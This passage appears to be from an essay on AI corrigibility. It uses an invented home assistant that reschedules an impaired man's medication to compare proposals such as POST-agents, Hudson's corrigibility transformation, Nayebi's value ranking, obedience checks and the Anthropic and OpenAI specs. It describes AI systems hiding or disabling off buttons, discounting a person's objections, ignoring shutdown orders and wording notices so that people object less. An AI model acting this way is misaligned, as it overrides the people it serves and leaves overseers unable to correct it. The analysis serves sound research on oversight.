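| | Doses if he switches it off tonight | Doses if it runs until tomorrow | Chance that it runs until tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Hides the button | 0 | 2 | 90% |

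An ordinary assistant compares the expected number of doses, which is 1.2 if it leaves the button alone and 1.8 if it hides it, so it hides the button. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Leaving the button alone is better by one dose in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and it has worked in simple agents.

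An agent that ignores its chances of being shut down can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its owner 1 dollar by working or 2 dollars by stealing, and will earn another 100 dollars if it is still running later. The chance that someone shuts it down before then is 99 percent if it steals and 1 percent if it works. Working would earn about 100 dollars on average, compared with 3 for stealing, but the agent steals because it ignores the chance of shutdown. Thornley replies that people can at least shut such an agent down and retrain it. The method also covers only shutdown. A POST-agent has no special reason to move a tablet back to eight, or to avoid annoying the man so much that he switches it off.

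In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) criticises POST-agents for giving too much weight to outcomes in very unlikely futures, and proposes rewriting the agent's goal instead. The agent is first given a way to reject any correction without penalty. Its new goal then scores each action by how well it would do under the old goal if the agent rejected corrections, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximises only the score of its present choice, so it gains nothing later from having escaped correction.

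In an invented example, carrying out the new schedule is worth 10 to the assistant, disabling the man's button costs 1, and the bonus is 0.1:

| | Score under the old goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on and rejects corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the button | 9 | 9 to 9.1 |
| Carries on and accepts corrections | 4 | 10.1 |

Accepting corrections ranks last under the old goal, because the man will probably stop the change, but first under the new one. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding correction for its own sake. Hudson also proves that the agent performs as well as before until someone corrects it, provided that a condition on how the agent's goal affects its surroundings is met.

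Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, some with proper authority and some without. Agents with the new goal usually disabled only the tiles without proper authority, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision led to a correction. An agent with a large reward for being corrected did fairly well, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it to get itself corrected. The agent with the new goal came closest to the intended behaviour.

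The method hasn't been tried on large language models. It also gives the agent no firm reason to leave the button alone if disabling it carries no penalty. People still have to define which corrections count as proper, and an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

Nayebi proposes ranking the machine's values, from highest to lowest: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The machine adds up its scores on all five, with weights so unequal that no success at the task can make up for a failure on a higher value.

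In the off-switch game, Rob stopped asking Alice about hotels once her error rate passed a certain level. Nayebi's ranking has no such level, because the machine scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, however unreliable it estimates her judgement to be. The same holds when the machine has information that she lacks, which was enough to make it bypass her in Garber and colleagues' version of the game.

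But Nayebi also proves that a machine can meet the requirements for correctability and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that shutdown is harmless on average and that the overseer is vigilant, meaning she always stops an action when her information suggests that stopping is better. A delirious man isn't vigilant in this sense, and neither is a rater at the end of a long shift. In the multi-round version, every unapproved action counts as a failure, so the machine would have to ask about each step. Nayebi doesn't present the design as ready to use in current language models.

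### Capping the discount

A rule can limit what a system assumes when it weighs objections. As the earlier arithmetic showed, further objections cannot correct an assistant that assumes an impaired person objects to good actions at least as persistently as anyone objects to bad ones. A designer could forbid that assumption by capping the rate at which the assistant expects an impaired person to object to good actions.

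With the earlier figures, if the assistant may assume that impaired people object at most 50 percent of the time, three objections are enough to make "bad" more likely than not. A limit of 60 percent requires four objections, and a limit of 80 percent requires thirteen. A loose limit therefore guarantees that the man will eventually prevail, but he may give up first.

The assistant can also get round the cap without breaking it. If it becomes more confident in its schedules and lowers the starting chance of a mistake from 5 to 0.5 percent, the man needs seven objections under the 50 percent limit instead of three. It might also decide that he was asking a question rather than objecting. A capable system can find many such arguments, and some will be sound, which makes the others harder to spot.

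I think a better cap would limit what the assistant does instead of what it believes. For example, the assistant might have to restore the old time after a second objection to the same change, whatever it calculates. A separate program could count the objections, as in Carey's shutdown module. The cap would then be a binding rule that takes effect at the second objection instead of the first.

### Obeying first, to check the model

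Milli and colleagues suggest checking a robot's model of a person before letting the robot use it to overrule anyone. The robot obeys every order for a set number of rounds. After each order, it works out which weights on its list of features would best explain that order alone, and whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If the list is complete, its choice should nearly always match the order, because some set of weights will make almost any single order look best. If the two differ too often, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently.

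In simulations with ten rounds of obedience, a robot with missing features earned more with this check than without it. A robot with the right features did as well either way.

This check would catch the assistant whose straight-line model of loudness can't explain why the man asks for the middle volume.

The check would miss the problem with the water tablet. In that case, the only feature the assistant considers is the number of doses taken, and the man can choose either eight or nine o'clock. The assistant can explain any order for nine as a preference for more doses and any order for eight as a preference for fewer. Each of his twenty orders therefore makes sense on its own, and the assistant passes the check. Once the period of obedience ends, it fits the orders together and goes back to treating eight of the twenty as mistakes.

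Carey describes a stricter version of the check, in which the model must predict the person's orders with high accuracy. The assistant predicts only 60 percent of the man's orders, so it would fail and keep obeying him. But a system with a perfect model of a person who makes many mistakes would also fail, and would lose the value it could have added by sometimes disobeying.

Carey also found a fault that both versions may miss. Suppose a machine records a better action and a worse one under the same name and always performs the worse one. It will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, because its records don't show that the human keeps asking for the better one. If the better action is shutting down, the machine will pass the check and then permanently ignore shutdown orders. A home assistant that records "stop" and "pause" as the same command could make the same mistake.

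Milli and colleagues also advise giving the robot too many features rather than too few, which would help the man directly if the designer thought of sleep. Since no designer will think of everything, the assistant could also reserve some probability for reasons that aren't on its list. It couldn't identify such a reason, but it could take into account that asking him might be worthwhile.

### "Stop" and "go"

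Suppose that leaving the tablet at nine until the nurse's next visit does 10 units of harm if nine is wrong, and that going back to eight does 1 unit of harm if nine was right. Going back is then the better choice whenever the chance that nine is wrong is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. A single objection raised the assistant's estimate of that chance above 9 percent under every assumption in the earlier table.

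If the man tells the assistant to give him a double dose, complying may be the riskier choice. If complying gains 1 unit when he is right and does 10 units of harm when he is wrong, the assistant should comply only if it is at least 91 percent sure that he is right. So an assistant that doubts him equally in both cases can reasonably stop when he tells it to, yet question his request for a double dose.

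The wording of an instruction is a poor guide to whether it is a stop or a go. "Stop all my tablets" is a drastic new treatment for a man with heart disease, and a car that stops abruptly on a motorway may kill its passengers. A workable rule would define stopping as going back to the last arrangement that a competent person agreed to, or to some other state that people have checked in advance. Going back to eight o'clock would then count as a stop, while cancelling all the tablets would be treated as a go.

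Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, consider when a machine may refuse a command and when its user may overrule the refusal. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" while a driver is running a red light. They argue that a machine must give reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to override the refusal in some cases. They would generally let the user insist on a command that endangers only the user, but not on one that endangers bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. They depart from this rule in the guide dog example, where they say the owner should not have a choice. The paper sets out a position and reports no tests.

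### Asking someone else

When the assistant doubts the man, it can refer the disagreement to a second person. In an invented example, a nurse rejects 90 percent of bad changes and 5 percent of good ones. If impaired people object 90 percent of the time, the man's objections alone could never raise the assistant's estimate of the chance of a mistake above 21 percent. One objection from him and a rejection from the nurse would raise it to about 80 percent. If she approved the change instead, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent.

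This works only if she judges the schedule independently. If the assistant writes to her that he is agitated and refusing treatment, she may assess him and never look at the schedule. The assistant should send her the old time, the new time and his own words, and someone other than the assistant should decide whom it asks. Until she answers, the water tablet should go back to eight.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

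Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines a binding rule with a good deal of judgement. Askell and colleagues generally give safety priority over ethics and helpfulness. Safety here mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight, for example when an authorised person tells Claude to stop an action. They want this to hold even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could have given it mistaken values that it can't detect. Soares and his co-authors make similar demands for much the same reason.

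Claude's constitution does not require blind obedience, even towards Anthropic. Claude may disagree strongly through legitimate channels and may decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent. It may not lie, sabotage the work, try to escape or resist an instruction to stop.

The rule protects those with the authority to oversee AI systems, and Askell and colleagues write that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say. The man is only a user, so he has to rely more on another part of the constitution, where they ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". In their example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. They also ask Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing without being paternalistic. A developer who followed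 these instructions would have the assistant mention the missed doses and move the tablet back.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 to make faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' behaviour. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop them.

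The word "ordinarily" leaves room for discounting. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If the man once mentioned that he gets up at night, that memory can help explain why he wants the old time. But if the model's memory includes a note that he was agitated on Tuesday, the same guidance could lead it to take his words on Wednesday less seriously.

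In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already support the answers in many of the added examples, so those examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An instruction from someone who may be confused is one such case. OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully reflect the revision (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

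### Overseers who are mistaken, coerced or malicious

A machine that must obey every order will obey a delirious man, an operator held at gunpoint, or a grandson who sells his grandparent's tablets.

Limiting the binding rule to stops removes much of this danger. The grandson needs the assistant to release more tablets, so he gains little if it will only return to the last agreed timetable. But some criminals, such as burglars, would benefit from an alarm that anyone could switch off, which is why Hudson's definition covers only corrections that arrive through proper channels. Passwords and official channels help against strangers, but not when an authorised person is confused or being threatened.

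Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user force a machine to break a norm if the user understands what the machine will do and accepts liability for it. This rule may suit a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital, but it does little to help a man with a high fever, who can't meaningfully accept liability.

They also describe a driverless car that refuses to hand over control at night because people have had too many accidents after taking over then. The car bases its refusal on a record of accidents rather than on the passenger's request, so it would pass the first of the four tests for discounting an objection. It might do worse on whether the record applies to this particular driver.

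Doing without binding rules is also dangerous, because somebody then has to decide which orders a machine may ignore. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, argued against training models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A machine that obeys a mistaken person can harm that person, but a developer's faulty error model, installed in a million homes, can overrule a million people in the same way, and few of them will know that it has happened to others.

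A sensible design for the man's assistant might use both kinds of rules. The button that changes the time back to eight o'clock would always work, because a mistake there would do little harm. If he ordered the assistant to cancel all his tablets, it would phone a doctor straight away and pass on the order and his reasons. The assistant could weigh his other requests, with a cap on how far it may discount them.

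### Shaping which objections people make

All these rules apply only once someone objects, so a system can follow them and still act in ways that make people rarely object. For example, an assistant that manages a schedule might change it at three in the morning and mention the change in the tenth line of a cheerful message. This can happen without any intent to hide the change. If training rewards schedules that nobody reverses, the assistant will learn to favour whatever wording leads to fewer reversals.

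The requirement not to interfere with the button doesn't clearly cover this, because the man can still reach the button but doesn't know he has a reason to press it. In 2023 Carey and Tom Everitt added a requirement that a machine keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown whenever it would be beneficial. Hudson acknowledges that the corrigibility transformation doesn't ensure this by itself.

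Nayebi's ranking includes truthfulness, but a notice can be true and still leave out the nights. Nayebi argues that the value placed on avoiding irreversible effects would block true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. That wouldn't help the man much, because the assistant can easily move a tablet back and so would not classify the change as irreversible.

A developer can measure the effect by writing some of the notices by hand. Suppose 100 people, chosen at random, get the assistant's own message about a change like the man's, and 8 object. Another 100 get a plain notice: "Your water tablet now comes at 9 p.m. You may need to get up in the night. Press here to put it back." If 30 of them object, the assistant's wording is suppressing about 22 objections per 100 changes. The developer should then send everyone the plain notice and stop treating silence after the old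 messages as approval.
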